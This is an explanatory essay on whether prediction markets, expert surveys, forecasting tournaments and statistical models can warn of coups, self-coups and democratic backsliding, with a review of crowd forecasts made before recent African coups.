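# Can Prediction Markets, Expert Surveys and Forecasters Warn of Illegitimate Seizures of Power?

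## Coups, self-coups and backsliding, and how forecasts of them are made and scored

Political scientists divide illegitimate seizures of power into a few broad kinds. In a coup, soldiers or officials illegally try to remove the person who governs. In a self-coup, the person who governs breaks the law to stay in office or to escape its limits. Democratic backsliding is slower, with a government, usually an elected one, weakening elections, rights and the checks on its own power. Researchers predict such events with statistical models, and traders on prediction markets, volunteers in forecasting tournaments and panels of academics also estimate their probability. A newer worry is the AI-enabled coup, in which a person or small group uses advanced AI to do what once needed many human supporters. Anyone who wants early warning of these events needs to know what the probabilities refer to and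 how to tell good forecasts from bad ones.

### What counts as a coup

Soldiers took power in Madagascar on 14 October 2025 after weeks of protests, and President Andry Rajoelina fled. The elite unit behind the takeover had helped install him in a March 2009 coup, according to allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem*.

Many researchers would classify the event using the definition that political scientists Powell and Thyne chose after comparing 14 earlier studies in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). It counts illegal and open attempts by the military, or by other elites inside the state, to remove the sitting chief executive, whether or not anyone dies. The Tanzanian army drove Idi Amin out of Uganda in 1979, but that wasn't a coup under this definition because the army was foreign. A Thai general's blunt advice to the prime minister to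 step down in 2008 also wasn't a coup, because it was legal. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold that Powell and Thyne concede is somewhat arbitrary. The Soviet plotters who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 therefore failed.

They also leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments have reason to invent plots as an excuse for repression. Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot in October 2000, but the episode is not on the list because nobody can tell whether the officers would have acted. This coding is sensible, but it makes warnings harder to judge. If a government stops a real plot in time, the list shows no coup, and whoever warned of it looks mistaken.

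Powell and Thyne also left self-coups off their list, striking out 52 because the leader was the one seizing power, so a forecaster who works only from that list has no record of them. South Korea had a self-coup on 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and, according to the German research institute GIGA (2025), elite military units moved to occupy key institutions. The declaration lasted a few hours. John Chin and Joe Wright, who compile the Colpus dataset of coups, wrote in Asia Times that they treat such events as coups in reverse, in which the incumbent takes concrete, illegal action against the courts, the parliament or the winners of an election. They had recorded 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945, a third of them in the most recent decade. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups.

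Bolivia illustrates how Chin and Wright distinguish a self-coup from backsliding. In 2017, the courts allowed President Evo Morales to get around the limit on presidential terms. Chin and Wright think this harmed democracy, but they do not count it as a coup of any kind because the procedure was constitutional.

Erosion of this sort has no single date, so researchers measure it with ratings. The best-known ratings come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project at the University of Gothenburg that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with civil liberties, the rule of law, and parliamentary and judicial checks on the executive. V-Dem calls a country "autocratizing" when its score falls over a sustained period. It uses the term interchangeably with "backsliding", although the term also covers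 dictatorships that grow harsher.

### Rare events, and lists that disagree

Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. That is seven or eight attempts a year worldwide, with a peak in the mid-1960s and a decline since. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), which cites their work, put the total since 1950 at more than 490. Assuming about 170 countries, the average chance of an attempt in a given country was just under 4% a year over those 76 years, and it has been lower recently. Attempts also cluster in time, and DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) describes two coups and a foiled one in Africa within eight weeks.

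Backsliding is more common than coups. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, counted 44 countries autocratizing in 2025, nearly a quarter of the world's nations, up from 12 in 2005. A forecaster who always answers "no" will nearly always be right about coups but will be wrong about backsliding in many countries.

These counts vary widely between datasets. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realized coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies. Without the conspiracies, the total is 880, still far above the Council's figure for almost the same period. Much of the gap comes from the Cline Center's wider definition, which accepts plotters from outside the government, includes self-coups (which it calls auto-coups), and counts attacks on the top leadership of any branch of government. Powell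 and Thyne require an attack on the chief executive.

The storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 falls into this gap. The Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) classes it both as an attempted auto-coup, because President Trump took part in trying to displace the authority of Congress, and as an attempted coup by dissidents. Chin and Wright also list Trump's pressure on officials to overturn the election as an attempted self-coup. The day hardly seems to qualify under Powell and Thyne's definition, since nobody was trying to remove the sitting president. Two days after the event, the Cline Center found the evidence on two of its five criteria ambiguous, and its statement of December 2022 came almost two years later.

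Self-coups are the hardest events to categorize and count. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* (2015) does not classify them as coups. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) reviewed eight international datasets, found significant discrepancies among them, and arrived at 147 verified self-coups between 1950 and 2022. Chin and Wright's total of 46 is not comparable because it covers only democratically elected leaders.

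Datasets also revise their records of past years. An earlier Cline Center release, covering 1945 to 2023, held 1,000 events. According to the Center's version history, researchers have since added 161, of which 113 came from rechecking other scholars' lists and only 48 from the normal yearly review. The 113 include 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded. The Center also reclassified a December 2022 event in Brazil from "attempted coup" to "conspiracy", according to the same history. Powell and Thyne's live list carried a tentative entry for an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, with a notice that substantial revisions to the whole dataset would follow. V-Dem recalculates its scores for all years annually.

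This is a practical problem for forecasters because a question such as "Will there be an attempted coup in Brazil before the end of 2022?" could have resolved Yes under one version of the Cline list and No under the next. Resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a question, are therefore important. Good criteria name the source, the definition and the date on which the source will be checked.

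### Four ways to get a probability

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if soldiers remove a certain president this year, and it trades at 4 cents. Traders who think the chance is 10% will buy, pushing the price up, and traders who think it is 1% will sell, pushing it down. People read the price at which buying and selling balance as a probability, here 4%. This assumes that there are enough traders and that they care about little besides their average return. In a thin market, the best offer to buy may be 2 cents and the best offer to sell 9 cents, and the last trade, perhaps weeks old, is then a poor guide to anyone's opinion. Strictly, the price reflects the chance that the exchange will rule Yes under its own criteria, which may differ from the chance of what most people would call a coup.

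In a forecasting tournament nobody trades. Participants type in a probability, revise it as news arrives, and receive a score once the question closes. The organisers then combine the answers. The simplest way is to take the median. More elaborate methods drop stale answers, give more weight to people with a good record, and finally push the result away from 50%. A common formula for this last step, known as extremizing, turns a combined probability $p$ into

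$$\frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

With $a = 2$, a combined forecast of 80% becomes 94%. The reasoning is that each person has only part of the evidence and hedges accordingly, so when a crowd leans one way, its members together have better grounds for that view than any one of them. This adjustment calls for some caution with coups, because it also turns a combined 10% into about 1%. A setting that suits ordinary questions could therefore hide a weak but real warning.

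An expert survey collects specialists' answers to a question and reports the average or median. Usually nobody scores the answers afterwards. Some surveys, such as V-Dem's, collect ratings of current conditions, while others collect probabilities of future events. Only the probabilities are forecasts, though readers can easily mistake a falling rating for one.

Statistical risk models start from a table in which each row is a country in one year or month. The columns hold facts such as income, recent elections and past coups, and a final column records whether a coup attempt followed. The researcher fits a formula linking these facts to the outcome, then enters the latest facts to get a probability for each country. The outcomes come from one of the lists above, so a model fitted to a list without self-coups cannot estimate their risk.

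CoupCast was a model of this type that used data on elections, economics, conflict, leadership and politics. An article in The Conversation (2018) reported that the model projected an 81% chance of at least one coup attempt somewhere in the world in 2019, and a 55.5% chance of one in Africa. The worldwide figure can be this high even if each country's risk is low. If 170 countries had equal and independent risks, a chance of about 1% each would be enough to produce it. Real risks vary by country, and such a model is useful to the extent that it can distinguish high-risk countries from low-risk ones.

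### Scoring a forecast

Calibration and discrimination matter most, and a forecaster can have either without the other. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not.

The Brier score reflects both in one number. It is the average squared gap between the forecast $f$ and the outcome $o$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

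$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Some tournaments add up the gaps for Yes and for No, which doubles every score.)

Suppose one of ten countries has a coup during the year. Ada gives every country a 10% chance. Her squared gap is 0.01 for each of the nine countries without a coup and 0.81 for the tenth, so her score is 0.90 divided by ten, or 0.09. Ben gives 60% to the country that has the coup, 20% to each of two others and 2% to each of the remaining seven. His squared gaps are 0.16 once, 0.04 twice and 0.0004 seven times, so his score is about 0.024. Ada is perfectly calibrated, since one in ten of her 10% events happened, but her forecasts would not help anyone decide which country needs attention, whereas Ben's would. Ten cases are far too few to say whether Ben is calibrated.

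Someone who answered 0% every time would score 0.10, barely worse than Ada. The problem is worse with realistic numbers. The table compares three ways of forecasting coup attempts in a hypothetical year when four of 200 countries have one. The last column gives the area under the curve (AUC), a standard measure of discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen country with a coup attempt got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen country without one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5.

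| Forecast | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0% for all 200 countries | 0.020 | 0.50 |
| 20% for a watchlist of 20 that includes all four, 0% for the rest | 0.016 | 0.96 |
| 50% for the same watchlist, 0% for the rest | 0.025 | 0.96 |

Always forecasting "no coup" gets a Brier score of 0.020, where lower is better, compared with 0.25 for forecasting 50% for every country, but it gives no warning. A watchlist that assigns 20% to each of 20 countries includes every country that had an attempt, yet improves the score by only 0.004. If the same watchlist assigns 50% instead, it scores worse than always forecasting "no coup". A reader who knew the 50% forecasts were too high could lower them and still see which countries were most at risk, which a forecast of zero for every country can't show. A Brier score for rare events is therefore hard to interpret without the score for always forecasting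 "no coup" beside it.

### Four tests of a warning

The following chapters judge forecasts by four tests, the first of which is calibration. Calibration matters because people have to weigh the downsides of acting against the chance that the threat is real. It takes a long time to check when events are rare. If someone gives each of 100 countries a 2% chance of a coup in a given year, two coups should follow on average, but even if every forecast is right, there is about a one in seven chance of four or more. A single year with four coups is therefore only weak evidence that the forecasts were poorly calibrated.

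Discrimination comes second, along with the number of false alarms. On the watchlist above, 16 of the 20 countries had no coup. That would be acceptable if the response were to review evacuation plans, but far too many false alarms if it were to evacuate.

The third is lead time, the interval between a usable warning and the event. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that coups often happen suddenly, and that outside governments have more leverage during the early signs of democratic erosion than after a coup. A market price that jumps to 95% when tanks reach the palace is accurate, and it improves the score in contests that average scores over every day a question is open, but it comes too late for anyone to act on it.

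The last test is whether the forecast is specific enough to act on, which means identifying the country, who might try to seize power, how, and roughly when. A forecast of political turmoil in South Korea in the winter of 2024 would have been correct but of little use. If it had specified martial law, it could have prompted members of the National Assembly to plan how to reach the chamber, where 190 of the 300 gathered the night martial law was declared and voted to end it.

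## Four views of what forecasts can tell us about a seizure of power

People who study forecasting disagree about who could have given South Korea's lawmakers a warning that passed all four tests. Some would rely on market prices, some on specialists, and some on crowds and panels whose record has been checked and corrected. Others doubt that any of these can warn of a seizure of power.

### Trust the prices

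The case for markets goes back to Hayek (1945), who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that a central economic planner must fail because the facts a planner needs are never all in one place. He granted that a panel of well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge. But no panel has knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ship is about to sail half empty, and nobody can put that knowledge into statistics for a head office. Prices avoid this problem. If a source of tin fails, the few people who know buy elsewhere, the price rises, and users all over the world economise on tin without learning why.

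A plot against a president might leave traces of the same kind. Suppose a general's driver notices meetings at odd hours, a supplier gets an unusual order for fuel, and a diplomat hears that an officer's family has left the country. None of them has a theory of coups, and no researcher would think to survey them. In a prediction market, each would have a reason to bet on the president's fall, and the price would combine their separate hints.

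Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued for prediction markets for nearly 40 years. In the Cato Institute podcast interview *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, he distinguished his case from Hayek's. He said that markets in general pass on information but betting markets are unusually good at it, and he asked people to rely on the evidence for this more than the theory. Researchers have repeatedly compared markets with polls and committees on the same question at the same time, and by his account the markets did about as well or substantially better. Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and others wrote in a 2007 statement, quoted in Asterisk (2026), that prediction markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making".

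Hanson concedes that today's exchanges list whatever traders enjoy betting on. He would like the people who want an answer to pay for it. A foreign ministry worried about a small country could subsidise a market there, for instance by funding an automated trader that always offers to buy and sell and expects to lose money to anyone better informed. Under the pricing rule that Hanson devised for this purpose, a trader who moves the price of Yes from $p_0$ to $p_1$ earns

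$$b \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

if the event happens, where $b$ is an amount the sponsor sets in advance. If $b$ is \$10,000 and the contract opens at 2%, traders who push it close to 100% before a coup share about \$39,000. Traders who push it towards zero in a year without a coup share about \$200. The sponsor pays well for a true alarm and very little for reassurance.

Hanson came close to running a market of this sort. His *At Loooooong Last*, on Overcoming Bias, describes the Policy Analysis Market, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began funding in 2001. Traders would have forecast political instability and military activity in eight countries for each quarter. They could also have bet on combinations, such as how a withdrawal of US troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there and in neighboring countries. On 28 July 2003, a month before live testing was due to start,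 two senators complained that the government was planning to let people bet on individual terrorist attacks, which Hanson says was false. The secretary of defense announced the cancellation the next morning.

The people who know most about a planned coup have usually promised to keep it secret, so supporters of this view need a position on insider trading. Hanson told Roytburg (2026), in *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading*, that "you want them trading" because the purpose of the market is to inform decisions. Scott Alexander, who has promoted prediction markets on his blog for years, agrees. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, he wrote in January 2026 that insider trading "should only increase accuracy", and that it is bad for the other traders but good for people who only want the information. Hanson still sees some value in secrecy. He would let organisations use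 contracts to protect their secrets and let outsiders try to find them out, as journalists do. He argues that the logic of a law against officials trading would also stop them talking to reporters.

Some supporters would set different limits. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, a paper on the law of event contracts, proposes protecting informed traders but excluding any contract that gives participants a reason to influence the outcome. A contract on a coup could easily fall under that exclusion, because a military officer could buy Yes and then carry out the coup.

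Tyler Cowen, another economist, has used market prices to argue against fears about American democracy. In Marginal Revolution's *What are the markets telling us?* (2025), he noted that traders on Kalshi, a US exchange, made the Democrats slight favourites to win the presidency in 2028. Such odds for the opposition hardly suggest that elections are about to stop mattering, and Cowen asked whether they sounded like "the collapse of democracy". He invited anyone who thought the traders naive to bet against them. At worst, he said, they would be richer under the fascism they predict and could give the winnings to antifascist causes.

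### Trust the specialists

Unlike a plot, the erosion of democracy happens mostly in public. The facts are in the newspapers, and the hard part is seeing what they add up to. A law that lowers the retirement age for judges can look like a routine administrative change, but someone who has studied Hungary or Poland will remember that governments there used such laws to replace judges. People learn general patterns like this by comparing cases, and Hayek himself was willing to leave that kind of knowledge to experts.

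The fullest recent statement of this view is *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline*, a March 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It argues that political scientists know the comparative cases, including Turkey, India, Hungary and Poland, so they can recognise early erosion that ordinary traders miss. It adds that these experts lose nothing by stating what they believe, while traders have to consider whether a bet will pay, and that experts revise their ratings as events unfold. The post contrasts a steep fall in experts' ratings of American democracy with market odds that hardly moved over five months.

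The post also suggests why traders might leave a wrong price alone. Buying a contract that settles in 2029 ties up money until then, and a savings account may pay more than the contract is likely to. A price can therefore stay still because nothing has changed or because nobody would earn enough by correcting it, and an outsider can't tell which. The post also criticizes resolution criteria that few bettors would expect. One question about a US civil war requires at least 500 combat deaths within six months, and counts them only after the president has invoked the Insurrection Act.

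On this view, a sensible pessimist might therefore decline Cowen's invitation to bet. Witold Henisz, vice-dean of the Wharton business school, discussed executives who backed Trump because nothing terrible had happened to them in his first term. He told Wharton that the ultimate tail risk, meaning a rare but extreme outcome, was a change of political institutions towards authoritarian rule. "Markets aren't really good at pricing that," he said.

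The March 2026 post accepts that markets work well on elections a few months away. It also acknowledges that the political scientists in its main survey lean heavily Democratic, but says the survey asks about procedures, such as the independence of agencies, which an expert can rate poorly without taking a side on policy.

### Trust scored crowds and corrected experts

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, became known for showing how poorly calibrated political experts were. His later work is more hopeful. He and his colleagues ran teams of volunteers in forecasting tournaments funded by the US intelligence community, and won by picking out the best forecasters, training people and carefully combining their answers. They called the best ones superforecasters. They conclude that judging probabilities is a skill that improves with practice and prompt feedback, and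 that only scoring people's forecasts shows who has it.

In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain how forecasting skill helps someone who has to raise an alarm. Any forecaster can catch more real events by accepting more false alarms, so the useful comparison is how many false alarms two forecasters need to catch the same share of events. In their rough illustration, an ordinary forecaster who catches half of the events raises a false alarm in 31% of the cases where nothing happens, compared with 16% for a superforecaster. To catch 84% of the events, the rates rise to 67% and 50%. They leave officials to decide how many false alarms to tolerate, because that is a question of values, and see the forecaster's job as reducing the errors that come with whatever officials choose.

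They also answer people who think rare disasters can't be forecast. Nobody can prepare for every danger, so anyone who chooses which ones to prepare for has already judged their probability, perhaps without admitting it. It would be better to make those judgements openly and find out who is good at them. They ask what a prudent president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if the estimated risk of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10%, and whether the president would have been more likely to act if the briefers had had a measured track record.

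Some philosophers and economists have objected that a probability means nothing for an event that happens only once. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, trace this objection back to John Stuart Mill and Keynes. One reply they report is that every event is unique in some way, and whether we treat it as unique depends on which other events we group it with. South Korea's martial law in 2024 was a single event and also one of several dozen self-coups by elected leaders. Their own reply is to try to show that forecasts of one-off political events can be made more accurate.

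This approach can include specialists as well as volunteers. Bright Line Watch regularly polls political scientists about American democracy, and some of its surveys ask for the probability of particular bad events. For *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little worked with the project's researchers to compare past answers with what happened, and found that the experts had been far too pessimistic. Taking the median of a few hundred answers cancels much of the error peculiar to each expert, but it can't remove a bias they share. Little therefore also fits a curve relating the experts' past medians to how often such events occurred, and uses it to adjust new forecasts. For one threat in Trump's second term, a board with power to recommend the removal of generals, the adjustment lowered the median forecast from 70% to 41%. Little calls the pooled and adjusted forecasts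 "remarkably accurate", at least on the events used to fit the curve.

Metaculus, a forecasting site where people earn a reputation for accuracy but do not trade, offers another way to combine crowds with specialists. For its US Democracy Threat Index, Bright Line Watch supplied the questions and the site's users supply the probabilities. Users don't tie up money in their forecasts, so the savings-account problem does not arise. A reader pointed this out in a comment on the March 2026 post, which had treated Metaculus as another market.

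### Trust none of them as a warning

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compares prediction markets to fortune tellers because they give a probability without an explanation. Anyone can check the odds of drawing a heart by drawing cards repeatedly, but analysts of world affairs mostly deal with events that seldom or never repeat, so their probabilities express a degree of belief. American intelligence standards therefore call for both a probability and a statement of how much confidence analysts have in the evidence behind it. A market price doesn't include that statement of confidence, since nobody can tell whether the last buyer had inside information or had been reading social media. Governments also bluff by taking steps that make conflict look more or less likely, and traders who react to the bluff move the price. According to the article, a forecast has to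 explain how the outcome could come about and defend that explanation.

Intelligence officers have long drawn this contrast, and Davis (1995) put it in the title of an essay on the mission of the CIA's analysts, *Facts, Findings, Forecasts, and Fortune-telling*. A minister who hears that a country has a 7% chance of a coup does not learn which unit might move, who would give the orders, or what would make it back down.

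Better methods might not help. *Limits of Prediction*, an article in the CIA's own journal, objects that the official inquiries after each intelligence failure tend to conclude that slightly more information or coordination would have been enough. It counts this conclusion among the inquiries' "great deceits". Seizures of power are even harder to predict because plotters hide on purpose. If they are competent, the few people who know are frightened, and the public evidence looks the same as in a year when nobody is plotting.

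Because coups are rare, most of a superforecaster's alarms would probably be false. In the earlier example, four of 200 countries have a coup attempt. On Tetlock's rough figures for a superforecaster, an alarm that catches two of the four also goes off in about 31 countries that have no attempt. The real result could well be worse, because Tetlock and colleagues drew those figures from questions with much more likely outcomes, and they accept that the benefit of their methods should shrink towards zero as events get rarer.

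Their chief opponent on this point is Nassim Taleb, the former trader who wrote *The Black Swan*. In *The Probability Conflation* (2023), Taleb, Richman and colleagues argue that expert judgement fails to reflect tail risk and that tournaments do not suit the methods needed to study it. Tetlock and colleagues give a fair example of this worry in their own paper. Getting better at forecasting next year's small changes in temperature doesn't help someone who misses a one-in-10,000 chance of a sudden three-degree jump. Taleb wants alarms about dangers to whole systems and accepts many false ones, but he rejects the idea that a good score on ordinary questions is a reason to trust someone on extreme ones. Applied to coups, his view would suggest spending less effort on estimating the odds and more on preparing.

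Some critics think publishing the odds could do harm. GZERO Media's *The case against political prediction markets* warns that when news outlets report a jump in the odds as the informed consensus, they affect what the public sees as likely and even legitimate. Alexander wondered whether some Iranian official might stay loyal if the supreme leader had a 20% chance of losing power but defect if the chance were 40%, and offered this as a possible benefit of accurate prices. In a coup, wavering officers would also be watching the odds, and plotters with money could try to push the price up to win them over.

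### Few people hold only one of these views

Alexander trusts prices on protests in Iran, but he lists whether Trump will turn America into a dictatorship among the big questions that exchanges handle badly because they're distant, conditional or hard to settle. The Asterisk article is by a former technology chief of Metaculus who calls himself a prediction-market optimist. On early warning, though, he is close to the sceptics. He finds "useful monitoring of risks, but not detection of them", because a story must already be big before it attracts enough traders.

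Little's results also lend some support to the specialists' side. Scholars of American politics were the most accurate of the experts, and events that the whole panel rated very likely usually happened. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock's group, examined slower changes and found that specialists had an edge on some topics and none on others. Accuracy also faded faster with time on the topics where expertise had not helped in the short run.

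The Lowy Institute has published both sides of the argument over prediction markets in intelligence agencies. *Wanna bet* recommends that agencies run markets among their own staff, to draw on analysts outside the team assigned to a question. The later article replies that secrecy rules exist to keep those analysts apart. The March 2026 post argues that traders underrate the danger of authoritarian capture, but the post it follows took a different view. *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible*, from October 2025, cited markets and experts together as evidence of that danger, although it warned that markets tend to overprice unlikely events far in the future. The two posts could both be right, but only about different questions.

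### The questions of fact

Much of this is a disagreement about facts, and evidence can settle some of it.

1. Do forecasters foresee coups? Supporters of markets and scored crowds need the countries that had coups to stand out beforehand. Sceptics expect the alarms to fall on too many countries to be of use.
2. Does anyone foresee sudden moves by sitting leaders? A president can declare martial law after telling very few people, which leaves little for a crowd to pool. Specialists may do better here if such leaders behave recognisably beforehand.
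3. Do experts exaggerate? If they do, it also matters whether they do so consistently, because Little's correction only works if next year's experts are about as gloomy as the last ones.
4. Can anyone put a sensible probability on an unlikely event that is years away? Cowen's argument assumes that traders would correct a foolish price. The March 2026 post assumes that they'd rather have the interest.
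5. Do secrets reach prices, and soon enough? Hanson and Alexander have a good argument that an insider's trade makes the price more accurate. It doesn't follow that the insider trades weeks ahead, when a warning is worth most, and someone who fears discovery has a reason to wait.
6. Does any of this carry over to AI? The past record is about plots that needed many helpers. If advanced AI replaces most of them, fewer people will know enough to trade or to talk, and specialists have no earlier case to compare it with.

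## How well crowds and statistical models have foreseen coups

A few crowds and models made numerical forecasts of coups before they happened, so forecasters' ability to foresee coups can be partly checked. The longest public series of these forecasts comes from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa* (2024), a question on a forecasting site run by the American research organisation RAND. Participants estimated the chance of a successful coup anywhere in Africa in the six months after each forecast. The question ran from 29 August 2024 to 12 October 2025 and drew 838 forecasts from 95 people.

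### A rolling question about Africa

The organisers divided the run into eight windows and scored each separately. For each window, the table gives the crowd's last forecast, the date six months later, and whether a successful coup had taken place by then.

| Forecasts made | Final crowd forecast | Six months ended | Successful coup? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 Aug to 1 Oct 2024 | 53% | 1 Apr 2025 | No |
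| 1 Oct to 1 Nov 2024 | 51% | 1 May 2025 | No |
| 1 Nov to 1 Dec 2024 | 54% | 1 Jun 2025 | No |
| 1 Dec 2024 to 1 Jan 2025 | 49% | 1 Jul 2025 | No |
| 1 Jan to 1 Feb 2025 | 43% | 1 Aug 2025 | No |
| 1 Feb to 1 Mar 2025 | 45% | 1 Sep 2025 | No |
| 1 Mar to 1 Apr 2025 | 41% | 1 Oct 2025 | No |
| 1 Apr to 12 Oct 2025 | 28% | 12 Apr 2026 | Yes (Madagascar) |

The 41% forecast missed by eleven days, since the coup in Madagascar began on 12 October. Anyone who takes the date from the question's own resolution note will be a month out, because the note puts the event on "Sunday, 12 September 2025". That day was a Friday. Connor (2025), in *Madagascar*, reported for the German broadcaster DW on Sunday 12 October that the elite CAPSAT unit claimed control of the armed forces and that President Rajoelina said an illegal seizure of power was under way. An Associated Press story, the Jamaica Gleaner's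 *Madagascar’s president ousted in military coup after weeks of youth-led protests* (2025), has him falling two days later. (The question's background also places the death of Chad's president Idriss Déby in January 2021. He died that April.)

A forecast of about 50% may sound like an alarm, but it could also just reflect how common coups are in Africa. If coups arrive at random, at a steady average of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of at least one in $t$ years is

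$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

One participant at the RAND Forecasting Initiative took a total of 104 successful African coups since 1960 from Powell and Thyne's work, which is 1.61 a year over the 64.7 years to August 2024. For half a year, $\lambda t$ is 0.80, so the formula gives a 55% chance of at least one successful coup ($1 - 0.45$). The crowd's opening forecast was 53%.

The participant also calculated the share of past six-month periods with a successful coup. It was 53% since 1960, but 29% in the 2010s and 85% in the 2020s up to that point. With the Cline Center's wider list, the share since 1960 was 66%. The participant settled on 48% and argued for staying near it, because explicit warnings seldom precede coups and Africa is so large that trouble in one country makes little difference to the overall risk.

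The base rate depends heavily on the years it covers. Powell and Thyne counted eight successful coups in Africa from 2021 to 2023, according to Index on Censorship's *Africa’s appetite for coups grows as military leaders strengthen their grip* (2025). At that pace, the formula gives a 74% chance of at least one successful coup within six months. Yet after soldiers took over Gabon on 30 August 2023, the continent had no successful coup for more than two years. The nine coups from 2020 to 2023, plus those in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025, bring the rate since January 2020 to about 1.6 a year, for which the formula again gives 55%.

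The crowd lowered its forecast as time passed without a coup. Its final 28% matches a rate of 0.66 coups a year, roughly the pace of the 2010s. Lowering the forecast was reasonable, since two quiet years are decent evidence that a wave of coups has passed, but it meant the forecast was at its lowest just as the answer became Yes. The 28% is harder to excuse given what was already happening in Madagascar. Protests there had lasted for weeks, and International IDEA's *Madagascar* (2025) reports that CAPSAT's soldiers joined the protesters on 11 October, a day before the question closed. The chance of a coup somewhere in Africa can't be lower than the chance of one in Madagascar, so the crowd was giving Rajoelina at least a 72% chance of avoiding a coup over the next six months. Perhaps many participants hadn't looked at the site that weekend.

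The eight final forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time. Forecasting 48% every time would have scored 0.24. These scores are weak evidence, because the forecast windows overlap so much that they cover only about two separate half-years, but they give no reason to think that the crowd had information beyond the base rate.

### Before particular coups

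A foreign ministry can't use a continent-wide forecast to decide which embassy to call. It would need forecasting questions on individual countries, and those were scarce and mostly late.

Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, a public site that grew out of Tetlock's tournament team, seem to have had no questions about a coup in Niger or Gabon before one happened. Niger's presidential guard deposed President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July 2023. Metaculus' *Will Mohamed Bazoum, Nigerien President, return to power before August 31, 2023?* (2023) opened on 3 August. Its 153 forecasters gave a final probability of 0.2%, and he did not return. Good Judgment Open's *Between 1 August 2023 and 30 November 2023, how many total fatalities* (2023) also came after the coup. Metaculus' *Who will be the de facto leader of Gabon* likewise followed that country's coup and lists the general who led it among its options.

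In August 2025 a Metaculus user opened *Will there be a successful coup in Africa or Latin America* (2025), which ran to the end of the year, but it had only three forecasters when Madagascar's soldiers moved against the government. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, 49 traders had taken part in *Which country will have a coup d'état during 2025* by early August. They put Syria at 34% and Haiti and Niger at 14% each. Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau and Benin were not among the 20 highest-priced options. At least one trader bought Madagascar in October, linking to a newspaper report that the army had taken power.

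Guinea-Bissau is the closest case to a success. On 17 November 2025 Metaculus opened a new version of its question on whether there would be a coup in Africa or Latin America before the new year, and 97 forecasters, including bots, put the probability at 30%. At a rate of 1.6 African coups a year, the formula gives 18% for a 45-day period, so the crowd's forecast was well above the base rate. Metaculus annulled the question on 19 November, so the forecast was never scored. A week later soldiers in Guinea-Bissau arrested the president, a day before officials were due to announce the election results. The forecast was good, but the forecasters weren't asked to name a country.

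Soldiers in Benin tried and failed to remove President Patrice Talon on 7 December 2025, and nobody seems to have posed a forecasting question about Benin beforehand. In June 2026, 30 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a coup in Africa or Latin America by 1 September at 35%. The latest African attempt came on 29 August, again in Niger, where soldiers fought forces loyal to the junta in the capital for several hours, but the junta held on (Salah Ben Hammou, *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers*, allAfrica, 2026). Because the attempt failed, the forecast counts against the crowd, although the danger in Niger was real.

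Other regional and country questions resolved No. On Metaculus, 22 forecasters gave a probability of 25% on a regional question covering the twelve weeks before 1 May 2025, and 17 gave 19% on *Will there be a successful coup in Cameroon before 2026?* These outcomes don't make the forecasts bad, since events given a probability of about 20% should usually not happen. However, Cameroon got more attention from coup forecasters than any of the countries where soldiers acted in 2025.

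A crowd can only forecast coups in the countries a question lists. Metaculus' *Which of these nations will experience a successful coup d'etat before 2040?* listed 73. By January 2025, 147 people had given forecasts on it, with Syria at 80%, Haiti at 67%, and Mali and Libya at 60%. The list included Finland, at 0.7%, and the Netherlands, at 0.8%, but left out Niger, Gabon, Madagascar, Guinea-Bissau and Benin. It also left out Burkina Faso, which had two coups in 2022, so whoever drew it up was not working from a record of coups.

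Polymarket, a large crypto-based exchange where people bet real money, seems to have had no contract on any of these African countries before their coups. Its coup contracts in 2026 were about great powers. In May, a contract on a coup attempt in Russia that year cost 10 cents on the dollar, according to Orrery's *Russia coup attempt in 2026?*, which displays the exchange's data. Trading over the previous day came to about \$1,100. BetaPoly's *China coup attempt before 2027?*, on another site that displays Polymarket data, showed 3%. Both contracts run to 31 December.

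### A small market on world politics

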